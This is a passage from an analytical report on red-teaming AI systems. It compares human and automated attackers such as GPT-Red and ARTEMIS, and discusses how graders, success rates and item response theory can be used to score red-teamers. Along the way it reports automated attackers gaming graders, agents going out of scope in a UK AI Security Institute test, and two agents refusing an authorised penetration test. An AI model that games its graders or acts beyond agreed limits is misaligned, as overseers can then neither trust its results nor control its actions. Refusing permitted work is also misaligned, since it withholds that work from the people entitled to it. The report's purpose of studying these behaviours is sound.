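Another helped test an AI system for weather prediction. When his team got it to produce fabricated disaster reports, managers thought these might make good publicity on social media. But when the team also got into the underlying system and paused the sensors connected to it, the managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. That left the weakness in place, and the defenders had no way to fix it. If the sensors were in use, though, the managers had a good reason to object. The university in the penetration-testing trial avoided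 such a dispute by banning destructive actions beforehand and asking participants to document what would have been possible.

Sometimes testers are restricted to a list of terms from the start. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it in their meetings. A list makes grading easy, but a reply can do a great deal of harm without containing a forbidden word. A company might settle for this to avoid regulators' attention. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant because regulators would go after only the worst offender.

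One manager steered the red team away from attacks that were already public, assuming the engineers would have fixed them. That assumption would take little time to check. Reused attacks did well in the prompt-injection competition, so a team that must always invent new attacks may miss failures that almost anyone could reproduce.

Red teams also tended to be small and junior. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted entirely of part-time interns. Ren and colleagues argue that this makes it harder for red-teamers to get their findings taken seriously. The work can also drive people away. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to staff who had to look at disturbing material. One woman said that men on her team had left or moved to other work after objecting to reviewing AI-generated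 pornography, and that managers then gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. When people leave, the organisation loses what they had learned about its models.

Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, when a serious finding is easier to fix and the people who report it are less likely to seem like a threat to the launch. The argument is convincing, but the model will keep changing until release, so the team would have to repeat much of the early testing. A manager who resents paying for one round may not agree to several.

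## What people add when attacks are automated

A program can repeat its attacks on every new version of a model, which makes automated attackers attractive to a company that doesn't want to pay people for another round of testing. Whether the company still needs human red-teamers depends on what they can find that a program can't.

### Hundreds of people against one search

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave people and an automated search the same prompt-injection tasks. They mainly wanted to show that published defences are weaker than their inventors had reported, and they got past all 12 they tried.

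In the automated search, a language model wrote candidate attacks, the researchers' software ran them against the target, and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10. The first model then tried to improve on a selection of earlier attacks, for up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers entered an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it dealt with their attack, then try again.

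Human participants and an automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. The participants together broke all 29, while the search broke 20 (69%). Only three people tried every scenario. The best of them broke about 22 (75%), and the other two did worse than the search.

Pooling everyone's results makes people look more effective, because only one person has to succeed. If 300 people each have a 2% chance of breaking a scenario, almost all will fail, but the coverage formula gives a 99.8% chance that at least one succeeds. The search had only one run at each scenario. Nasr and colleagues think it would have done much better with several, because its results varied a lot between runs.

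Comparing a program with the average person understates what people can do as a group. In the same example, the average person succeeds 2% of the time, so a program with a 69% success rate looks 35 times as good, even though the group would beat it. In practice, beginners and people who keep resubmitting an attack that doesn't work also lower the average. In one of the competition's travel scenarios, the success rate per submission against GPT-5 rounds to 0.0%, yet Nasr and colleagues report that entrants defeated every challenge.

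Neither number helps a developer much in deciding whether to hire one good red-teamer. The three people who tried every scenario are a better guide, but the best of them beat the search by only about two scenarios, and another run of the search could have come out ahead. The three also put more effort into some scenarios than others. On the other hand, people had less information than the search, because nobody told them which defence they faced, or whether there was one, while the search received the confidence score of any detector it had to get past.

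### An attacker trained on its targets

The search used a general-purpose language model to write its attacks, whereas OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to write them. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe how an attacking model and several defending models improved by competing with each other. The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. As the defenders improved, simple attacks stopped working and the attacker had to find others. GPT-Red can also send a draft attack to its target, see the result, and revise the draft, much as a human red-teamer would.

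OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%, according to OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

The 13% probably understates what people can do. Dziemian and colleagues found that participants in the original competition had together broken at least 35% of the scenarios on every model, so 13% is unlikely to be the share that people broke. Wallace and colleagues call the measure an average attack success rate. They took scenarios containing human-written attacks, removed those attacks, and had GPT-Red write new ones. The human figure is therefore most likely the success rate of saved attacks when OpenAI ran them on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 joined the competition only for its last wave, so people had written many of those attacks for other models, whereas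 GPT-Red could test its drafts on GPT-5.1.

The results for GPT-5.5, which hadn't had GPT-Red's special training, fit this explanation. It did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could try out drafts. Some of GPT-Red's lead therefore seems to come from testing its attacks on the target and revising them, which people can also do in a live exercise.

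GPT-Red is still more useful than a three-week competition for this kind of testing, because OpenAI can run it whenever a model changes. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When the company reran the old human attacks on GPT-5.6, none worked. (A human check found that the one success the grader recorded was a mistake.) GPT-Red still succeeded in a few per cent of its attempts. But only GPT-Red could adapt to the new model, so this mostly shows how quickly saved attacks go out of date.

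NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, calls red-teaming competitions "a unique way" to assess how secure AI systems are under attack. CAISI argues that human attackers adapt, but this is a weaker reason to use them now that an automated attacker can adapt too.

Wallace and colleagues caution that their result doesn't make GPT-Red "universally better than human red-teamers", because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it hasn't explored. It has also had less training on images, jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside red-teamers alongside it.

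It isn't clear that GPT-Red is more inventive than people, either. OpenAI credits an early version with finding a new class of attack, which imitates the target's reasoning. But participants in the late-2025 competition had used the same basic idea in nearly 14,000 attempts, without GPT-Red's help, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. GPT-Red may still have found it independently.

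### People who write scripts

Many attackers combine manual work with automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a platform of AI hacking puzzles owned by the researchers' company, Dreadnode. In a typical puzzle, a chatbot guards a secret and the attacker has to extract it. The researchers used the timing, number and content of messages to work out who had automated their attacks.

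People who used automation at some point solved 69.5% of the puzzles they attempted, compared with 47.6% for people who worked only by hand. Within the first group, those who relied on automation alone solved 76.9%, while those who mixed the two methods on the same puzzle solved 63.1%. Mulla and colleagues still recommend a mixture, with people supplying the ideas and programs trying out variations. That could be good advice despite the lower success rate, because people may switch methods only when they are struggling with a puzzle.

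The choice of puzzles explains almost none of the 22-point gap. The success rates for each puzzle suggest that manual attackers would have solved about 48% if they had faced the same mix of puzzles as automated attackers, which is almost exactly what they did solve. But the two groups contained different people. Someone who writes a program to attack a chatbot can code and has decided to persist, while the manual group includes everyone who typed a few messages and left. The labelling rules widened this difference by treating any session of ten or fewer messages as manual.

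Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated attacks. Mulla and colleagues say manual attacks were about 5.2 times as fast, but these medians differ by a factor of nearly 8. As they point out, few people would bother to automate a puzzle they could solve in a couple of minutes, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is faster on the same problem.

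Two of the study's examples show the difference between manual and automated attacks. One person got a chatbot's secret on the twelfth try by turning the request into a game. On another puzzle, an automated attack failed 613 times before it worked. Few people would have kept going that long by hand, but somebody still had to set up the automation. The study therefore compares people working by hand with people using automation, and it can't show how well a machine would do without them.

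### AI agents in the live trial

The AI agents in Lin and colleagues' penetration-testing trial worked more independently, though they were attacking a university network, not an AI system. The researchers built and tried two versions of an agent called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to up to eight other models at a time and a separate module checks their findings.

| | Reports | Valid reports | Overall place | Cost per hour |
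|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 2nd | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 7th | $18 |
| Ten professionals | 71 | 69 | 1st to 13th | About $60 each |

The better version beat nine of the ten professionals. It would also have come second if only severity had counted, so its rank doesn't depend on the trial's debatable way of scoring complexity. But it cost about as much as a professional. The $18 version came seventh, and nearly half of its reports were false. Neither price includes the time of the researcher who watched the agents throughout.

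Some false reports came from the agent mistaking failed logins for successful ones. The site sent the agent back to the login page with a code meaning that the page had loaded correctly, and the agent took the code as proof that it had logged in. A person looking at the screen would have seen the login form again.

The agents also missed weaknesses because they had difficulty with graphical interfaces. Eight of the professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a web page. ARTEMIS reported minor configuration faults in the same software and moved on without finding this critical weakness.

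Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses that it had missed but people had found. It found each one at least once, although one took the most detailed hint. They conclude that its main problem was recognising signs of a weakness rather than exploiting it. If so, a person could help a lot by pointing the agent at a suspicious page. But four weaknesses are a small sample, and newer models may need fewer hints.

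Human skill also went into building the agent. GPT-5 outscored five of the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS but only two when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Two other agents refused the task, even though ARTEMIS used the same models.

### A tool that suggests attacks

Automation can also give red-teamers ideas. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which the user describes a character and a language model rewrites a harmful request to suit that character. The user can edit the result or ask for more suggestions.

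Eleven industry practitioners spent about 10 minutes attacking a model by hand, 10 minutes using a fixed menu of risks and attack styles, and 30 minutes using the new tool. All of them said the tool had produced prompts they wouldn't have thought of, and several used its suggestions mainly when they were stuck. Because everyone used the methods in the same order and spent the most time with the tool, the study can't show whether it made their attacks better.

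Participants who edited the tool's prompts more had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who invented more characters had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues suggest that refining prompts is a better use of time than inventing characters. That may be right, but someone who makes more edits also gets more chances to succeed, and time spent on characters leaves less time for editing. The counts may also contain a mistake, because the researchers list one participant as having no successes but elsewhere describe the same person jailbreaking the model. With only 11 participants, one wrong count could noticeably change the correlations.

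Some participants were more willing to write harmful requests for a fictional character than for a version of themselves. One said writing "I" felt too close. Using a fictional character might make the work less upsetting, but it could also make the attacks less realistic. Another participant thought most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group, so a model playing a member of a group is a poor substitute for asking a real member.

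### Which jobs are left

If programs write more of the attacks, people may spend more time choosing targets, judging severity and checking results. The case for human checking is the strongest, because automated attackers, like human competitors, often exploit mistakes in the grader. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, although this revealed nothing useful about the defence. The researchers checked every attack by hand to make sure that none had merely fooled the scoring.

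GPT-Red's training produced a similar problem. In one task, the target was told not to use emojis, symbols or pictograms. An attacking model asked it to reply in Chinese, which the grader would count as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe such ambiguous cases as common tricks. A person can see that answering in Chinese isn't much of a security failure, but nobody can read every attack from a large training run. OpenAI used programs and language models to reject invalid attacks, and its researchers assessed how well that worked, so in practice people may mostly check the graders.

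Programs already make some choices about targets. In one test, GPT-Red selected which of ten data-theft tasks to attack next, and ARTEMIS chose where to look on the university's network. But people had set the attackers' goals and decided what they were allowed to touch. When GPT-Red attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, staff gave it a description, a simulation to practise on, and three goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It achieved all three. People also write an automated attacker's instructions, which can change what it finds.

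Searching for failures that nobody has thought to define is harder to automate. GPT-Red's training rewarded it for achieving the goals it was given, not for noticing a failure like GPT-4o imitating a user's voice. A more general model might notice such failures, but none of these comparisons tested for that.

There is little evidence that people judge severity better than models do. Professionals in the live trial sometimes misjudged it badly, and none of these studies had people and models rate the same findings. A company may still want a person to make the final decision because somebody has to answer for it.

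People also have a new job when attacks are automated: keeping the attackers within the agreed limits. In a post on outside cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI describes a test that the UK's AI Security Institute began in July 2026. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. The institute still identified 19 events in which agents went out of scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. In the university trial, where a researcher watched the agents and could stop them at any time, none went out of scope.

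## How to measure the quality of a red-teamer

A good measure of a red-teamer separates the person's skill from the target model, the effort spent and the grader, but attack success rate combines all four. If a developer is choosing between a red-teamer who succeeded in 60% of attempts on an earlier job and one who succeeded in 15%, the first may be more skilled, or may have attacked a weaker model, retried each attack until it worked, or had a more lenient grader.

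### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and the tasks and the grader must measure that quantity accurately. The paper is about comparing AI systems and attack methods, but both conditions also make sense for comparing red-teamers.

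In one published comparison, one attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another on 31%. The more successful method collected 392 replies to each request and used a model to pick the most promising one for grading, while the other collected only one reply. If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, someone who sends it 392 times has about a 98% chance of at least one success. Much of the gap could therefore come from the number of attempts.

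Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the model's randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 replies counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on the same model, though with a different grader.

Human red-teamers retry too, so an organiser comparing them should give everyone the same number of tries at each task and log every try. Without detailed logs, the comparison often can't be corrected afterwards.

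Organisers also have to decide whose attempts count as effort. In Anthropic's later bounties, Cunningham and colleagues counted a user's queries only if the classifiers refused more than 5% of them, to exclude people using their access for something else. This rule is sensible for testing a defence, but in a ranking of individuals it could exclude a very good attacker whose queries seldom set off the classifiers.

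A red-teamer's score also depends on the tasks. One list of "harmful" requests that Chouldechova and colleagues checked included a question about using adult dating apps. Only one of the list's ten requests about political activities clearly broke the policy it was meant to break. A red-teamer given these tasks would look skilled for getting a model to answer ordinary questions.

### When graders disagree

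Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grading model.

To see how much this matters, the researchers gave the same 1,040 replies to eight automated graders. Half came from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, with both models under the same automated attack. One researcher also labelled every reply by hand.

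| Grader | Success rate against Llama 2 | Success rate against Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Researchers could conclude that Llama 3 was safer if they used the HarmBench classifier, or less safe if they used OpenAI Moderation. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. With the other six graders, the two models were within one percentage point of each other, so a reversal was possible but not typical.

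A grader can also get the overall success rate about right while crediting the wrong attacks. OpenAI Moderation counted 58 successes and the human counted 48, but only 13 replies were on both lists. Many of the others that OpenAI Moderation counted were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. If several people had written the attacks, the group's total would have looked plausible, but most of the credit would have gone to the wrong people.

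Graders sometimes disagreed about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding somebody's underwear, which two graders flagged for violence and two others treated as a parody. Other disagreements came from an arbitrary cutoff. One grader scored replies from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes but 1.3% if only 5s did. The human labels can't settle these disagreements conclusively, because they came from one person applying one definition.

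Even equally accurate graders can rank people wrongly. The expected result is:

measured rate = (true rate × share of real successes recognised) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures wrongly passed)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example about two AI systems that also applies to two people. Ana and Ben each actually succeed in half of their attempts, and the grader classifies 80% of each person's attempts correctly. It counts 76% of Ana's successes and 16% of her failures as successes, so her measured success rate is 46%. It counts 90% of Ben's successes and 30% of his failures as successes, so his measured rate is 60%. This could happen if Ben's style of attack produces rambling replies that sound dangerous.

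An organiser can correct for the grader's errors by having people check a random sample of each red-teamer's attempts, including those the grader rejected. These checks show what share of successful attempts the grader passed and what share of failed attempts it wrongly passed. Subtracting the second share from the measured success rate, then dividing by the first share minus the second, gives a corrected rate of 50% for both Ana and Ben.

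*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that model graders did little better than chance when compared with 6,642 human labels. However, the researchers labelled only replies that another automated grader had already called harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so the result reflects accuracy on difficult cases rather than overall. Getting several graders to agree didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they were nearly unanimous and still wrong. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) propose testing how stable a model grader is when its prompt changes, which is worth checking but doesn't establish that its grades are correct.

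Counting failed attacks as successes favours people who submit many attacks. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attacks, someone who submits 1,000 worthless attacks will be credited with about ten successes.

### Measures and how to game them

Several measures could replace a success rate. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists six for an automated attacker, including its discovery rate, its false positives and how often its findings recur. Most of the six would also work for people, but each can be gamed.

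| Measure | What it favours | How to raise it without better work |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Reliable attacks | Pick easy targets and repeat what works |
| Time to first failure | Quick results | Report something trivial at once |
| Severity-weighted score | Serious failures | Exaggerate the harm |
| Distinct findings | Breadth | Split one weakness into several reports |
| False reports | Careful checking | Report only the obvious |
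| Reproducibility | Stable failures and good notes | Ignore failures that seldom occur |
| Share of planted failures found | Thorough searching | Flag everything, or learn what planted failures look like |

Prizes can also distort the results. The competition that Nasr and colleagues ran paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt for each challenge. Anyone could take the prize by finding a shorter one, which encouraged people to keep working on challenges that somebody had already broken.

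*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of timing attackers. Contractors edited short pieces of fiction so that a character got hurt but a classifier didn't detect the injury. Without special tools, they took an average of 20 minutes per success against a basic classifier and 44 minutes against one trained on earlier attacks. A tool that suggested replacement words cut these times to 13 and 26 minutes.

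The researchers were measuring classifiers and tools, but part of their design would also suit comparing people. In the main experiment, they randomly assigned each contractor a classifier every day without saying which it was. They divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of successes.

That total should include the hours of people who found nothing. Counting only successful people's hours makes failures look quicker to find than they are, as it would in Anthropic's bounties.

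The time a tester takes to find a single failure is also a very noisy measure of their skill. If one tester finds failures twice as often as another, and both find them at random moments, the slower tester will still find one first a third of the time. Timing how long each tester takes to find several failures gives a better estimate. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) instead counted how many attempts forty red-teamers needed per success, which doesn't penalise people who think for a long time before typing.

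Scoring red-teamers only by how quickly they find failures gives a borderline failure the same credit as a blatant one. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that their contractors tended to submit borderline injuries, especially against the stronger classifiers. When the researchers used the same tool themselves, they found more blatant injuries, partly because they searched differently.

One of the researchers rated the severity of ten examples per classifier on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which classifier each example had fooled. Anyone rating findings to compare red-teamers should likewise not know who made each finding. Scores also depend on how findings are weighted. In the live penetration-testing trial, the formula gave more credit for exploiting a weakness than for confirming it.

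A failure should count as reproducible if other testers see it at about the reported rate, even when that rate is low. If a red-teamer reports a failure in 3 of 20 chats and a colleague sees it in 4 of 20, the report was accurate. Requiring a failure to appear every time would discourage people from reporting rare ones, such as a medical chatbot that recommends a fatal dose once in 200 chats.

### Planted failures

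Nobody has a full list of an ordinary model's failures, so an organiser who wants to know what share a red-teamer finds has to plant some. For instance, staff could change the instructions of the railway's chatbot so that it wrongly deducts the £10 fee when the railway cancels a train, add nine other errors, and count how many of the ten each tester reports.

Airports already test security officers by using software to add stored X-ray images of weapons to images of real passengers' bags. Supervisors track how many each officer catches. Under EU rules, many airports make officers who score too low retrain and pass a test before they return to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the added images.

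When 51 officers rated 600 of these images with planted threats, they judged 34% to be unrealistic in some way, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images showing loose items in a tray to be unrealistic, but only 8% of those showing a bag. An officer who learns to spot bad image editing could score well without being good at finding weapons. Similarly, a red-teamer could learn to notice clumsily inserted instructions in a chatbot.

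Riz à Porta and colleagues also explain that people miss more threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to report one. A tester who expects ten planted errors in an afternoon may be more alert than on a normal job, so the score could overstate how well they usually perform.

The test also needs copies with nothing planted, since a tester who calls every copy faulty will never miss a faulty one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) does this with AI auditors, which have to work out whether a model has one planted behaviour or none. Their instructions are to commit to the most likely behaviour even on weak evidence. This probably produces more hits and more false alarms, so organisers should give every tester the same instructions.

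Results from faulty and clean copies also show how much it means when a tester finds nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the important measure is the difference between how often a procedure succeeds against unsafe models and how often it succeeds against safe ones. Suppose a model is equally likely to be faulty or sound. If a tester who reports a problem in 90% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones finds nothing, the chance that the model is faulty drops from 50% to 10%. If a tester who reports a problem in the same 90% of faulty models but in 85% of sound ones finds nothing, the chance drops only to 40%.

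Kaur's point is about judging whole models, and the percentages are illustrative. A developer who only wants a list of things to fix may still prefer someone who can break every model, as long as the failures are real.

Ten planted failures are too few for a precise score. A tester who finds six has a measured rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. The test also covers only the kinds of failure the organiser has thought of, so it can't show who would have noticed a model imitating a user's voice before anyone knew this could happen.

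### Separating ability from difficulty

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, estimates how able people are and how difficult their tasks are at the same time. It does for yes-or-no results roughly what the mixed model did for harm scores in Anthropic's crowd exercise. In the simplest version, which *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) uses as its starting point, the chance of success is:

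P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A red-teamer whose ability equals the target's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. A red-teamer with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance against a target of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance against a target of difficulty 2.

A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain everyone's results. This works only if people's targets overlap. If one group attacks only model A and another attacks only model B, the results can't show whether the more successful group is better or its model is weaker. Each task should also have a fixed number of tries, or extra tries will raise a person's estimated ability.

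LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) describes a game that already rates its players in this way. Players try to get a model to say a particular "bad word", and the site treats each round as a match between the player and a combination of model and prompt. The rating formula is the one above, with the difficulty split into a part for the model and a part for the prompt. (The post's definition also counts a forfeit as a win for the player, presumably by mistake.) The ratings separate a player's skill from the target's difficulty, but they measure only one narrow skill, and the post doesn't report whether they predict how players do later.

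*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version of the formula that subtracts the grader's severity as well as the task's difficulty. With a grader of severity 1, the red-teamer who had a 73% chance against the easy target has a 50% chance.

All of these versions assume one number can describe a person's ability, which may be wrong. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to the results of 192 language models on eight safety tests. A single "safety ability" explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three separate abilities explained 77%. The test-takers were models rather than people, but an attacker and a doctor who red-team a medical chatbot would probably need separate scores too.

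The same data contradicted the assumption that every task separates strong from weak test-takers equally well. A more flexible formula can allow for these differences, but *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that it can give different ability scores to two test-takers with the same number of correct answers. Organisers would have to explain this to any contestant who lost a prize because of it.

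The biggest practical problem is that most exercises involve too few people. The live penetration-testing trial, for example, had only ten human testers. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that some widely used methods gave unreliable rankings when there were few test-takers or their abilities were unevenly spread. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate task properties well, and follows the advice to simulate data from the fitted model and check whether the method recovers the right answers.

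Item response theory can also account for red-teamers' use of AI tools. Peh and colleagues write about tests of office work, but their argument applies here. Suppose an automated attacker breaks 40% of the targets on its own. Anyone can score 40% by submitting its output, so 40% is the floor. A person who scores 55% has broken a quarter of the remaining 60%. By their formula, such a task gives only 27% as much information about this person as it would without the floor (1 − 0.40/0.55). They recommend measuring the floor with the best low-effort strategy available, and measuring it again whenever the AI changes.

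### Adjusting for few attempts

Three successes in five attempts and 60 in 100 are both 60%, but the smaller sample is much weaker evidence of skill. An organiser can allow for this by pulling rates based on few attempts towards the average for all red-teamers, as the mixed model did.

Suppose that red-teamers on similar targets usually succeed about 20% of the time, with a spread that matches a Beta(2, 8) distribution. This amounts to giving everyone two imaginary successes and eight imaginary failures before they start. The estimate is then:

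(successes + 2) / (attempts + 10)

| Result | Raw rate | Adjusted estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 5 | 60% | 33% | 13% to 58% |
| 60 in 100 | 60% | 56% | 47% to 65% |

The starting point should come from data on how much red-teamers differ. If they differ more than Beta(2, 8) allows, the adjustment will underrate a brilliant newcomer, and if they hardly differ, it will still overrate lucky beginners.

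The attempts also need to be independent. If someone sends 100 versions of one template to the same model and 60 succeed, the results provide much less evidence about their skill than 100 independent attempts would. It might be better to count each template once.

### Two testers on one scorecard

Suppose the railway hires Mira, a security tester, and Tom, a former ticket clerk, to test the same version of its chatbot for ten hours each. Mira soon gets it to reveal other passengers' bookings, then tries many variations of that attack. Tom mostly asks about refunds and missed connections. Both also search a separate copy with ten planted errors.

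| Measure | Mira | Tom | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 60 of 200 (30%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | Mira |
| Time to first failure | 10 minutes | 3 hours | Mira |
| Distinct failures | 3 | 6 | Tom |
| Severity score, with 8 points for a critical failure | 15 | 18 | Tom |
| Severity score, with 20 points for a critical failure | 27 | 18 | Mira |
| False reports | 1 of 4 | 4 of 10 | Mira |
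| Planted errors found | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Tom |

Mira found one critical, one high-severity and one low-severity failure. Tom found two high-severity and four low-severity failures. With the live trial's severity weights (8 for critical, 5 for high and 2 for low), Tom scores 18 and Mira scores 15. Raising the weight of a critical failure to 20 puts Mira ahead, 27 to 18. The railway should therefore choose its weights before it sees the results.

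Some of the gaps may also be due to luck. Two testers who each had a 45% chance of finding each planted error would differ by three or more errors about a quarter of the time.

If the railway is mainly worried about leaks, it has good reason to hire Mira again. If it already employs security testers but keeps getting complaints about refunds, Tom is probably more useful. Adding everything into one total would hide the information the railway needs to choose between them.

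### Whether scores last

A score is useful for hiring only if it predicts how someone will do on the next job. No published study appears to have scored AI red-teamers on one set of targets and then checked whether the scores predicted the same people's results on different targets or in a later month.

Research on other practical tests suggests that one target isn't enough. Peh and colleagues report that people's results in such tests depend heavily on which tasks they happen to get, and that doing well on one task predicts doing well on another only weakly. Suppose that people's results vary three times as much from one target to the next as their lasting abilities vary from person to person. The share of the variation in average scores that reflects lasting ability is then:

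1 / (1 + 3 / number of targets)

The figure is 25% with one target, 63% with five and 80% with twelve. The factor of three is invented, and estimating the real factor would require many people to attack several targets each.

Comparing scores across months is harder because the targets change. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. Against most targets, success depended on the gap between the two models' scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test, following an S-shaped curve much like the one in item response theory. The paper predicts that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve, but it tested no human attackers and represented people by a single score on that test. If the prediction is right, a red-teamer's success rate could fall every year while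 their skill stays the same.

To compare results across rounds, organisers could keep one old model in all of them, much as exam boards reuse some questions. They would have to watch for people who had looked up attacks on that model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response theory to flag models that fail easy questions but pass hard ones. A similar check might catch red-teamers who break a hard target with a borrowed attack but struggle with easy ones.

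Gray Swan's repeated prompt-injection contests might already contain the data for a first study of how consistently people score from one round to the next, if enough people entered more than one round. With 30 returning entrants, a correlation of 0.5 between rounds would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.73, so the study would need many more people to measure that consistency well. It would also leave out everyone who did badly once and never came back.

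## Whether red-teaming can be taught

Suppose the railway sends 20 ticket clerks on a two-day red-teaming course. They find an average of four planted errors in the chatbot before the course and six afterwards. The teaching may have helped, or the clerks may have improved only because they had more practice or had got to know that one chatbot. They may also forget everything within a few months.

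"Red-teaming can be taught" could therefore mean any of four things:

- Practice improves people's scores.
- Instruction improves them more than the same number of hours of practice alone.
- The improvement carries over to systems the person has never tested.
- The improvement lasts.

No controlled trial of training people to red-team AI systems appears to have been published. Feffer and colleagues controlled the instructions that attackers received, but the attackers were models. Contest records don't settle whether practice helps. In the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the overall success rate stayed roughly constant, but individuals could have improved without raising it if newcomers kept arriving and those who improved moved on to harder models.

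### A randomised trial with question writers

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues ran the closest thing to such a trial in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021). They wanted reading-comprehension questions that people could answer but language models would get wrong. Writing these questions is a little like red-teaming, although the writers didn't see how any model answered.

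The researchers randomly assigned online workers to four groups. One group only wrote questions, and another also explained each one. The other two groups took a tutorial with quizzes, then wrote questions in three small rounds. After each round, one of these groups received feedback based on experts' grades, and the other received feedback based mostly on fellow workers' grades.

| Group | Accuracy of RoBERTa (a language model) | Accuracy of UnifiedQA (another model) | People's lead over RoBERTa on clear questions | People's lead over UnifiedQA on clear questions |
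|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 88.8% | 93.6% | 7.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Questions and explanations | 86.5% | 91.4% | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Training with workers' grades | 81.8% | 88.1% | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Training with experts' grades | 81.3% | 87.7% | 13.9 points | 6.7 points |

(A "clear" question is one on which all the people who checked it agreed.)

Writers trained with experts' grades produced the hardest questions for the models, and on clear questions people's lead over the models was about twice as large as in the untrained group. However, only 58% of the trained writers' checked questions were clear, compared with 71% for the untrained group. Across all checked questions, people's lead over UnifiedQA was no larger than in the untrained group (3.0 points, compared with 3.3). Some of the extra difficulty therefore came from questions that confused people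 too. A red-teaming course could similarly raise its students' success rates by teaching them to submit borderline failures.

A bigger problem is that the researchers selected people while training them. They dropped the weaker writers after the tutorial and after every round, so only 20% of those who completed the tutorial reached the final round. They made no such cuts in the untrained group. The writers who remained might have written equally hard questions on their first day. These writers had also spent six or seven hours in training, so the study can't separate the effect of instruction from that of practice.

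Nangia and colleagues conclude that training works when experts do the assessing but not when other workers do. Experts may well give better feedback, but they may also be better at choosing which writers to keep, which would produce the same result.

### Trained and experienced software testers

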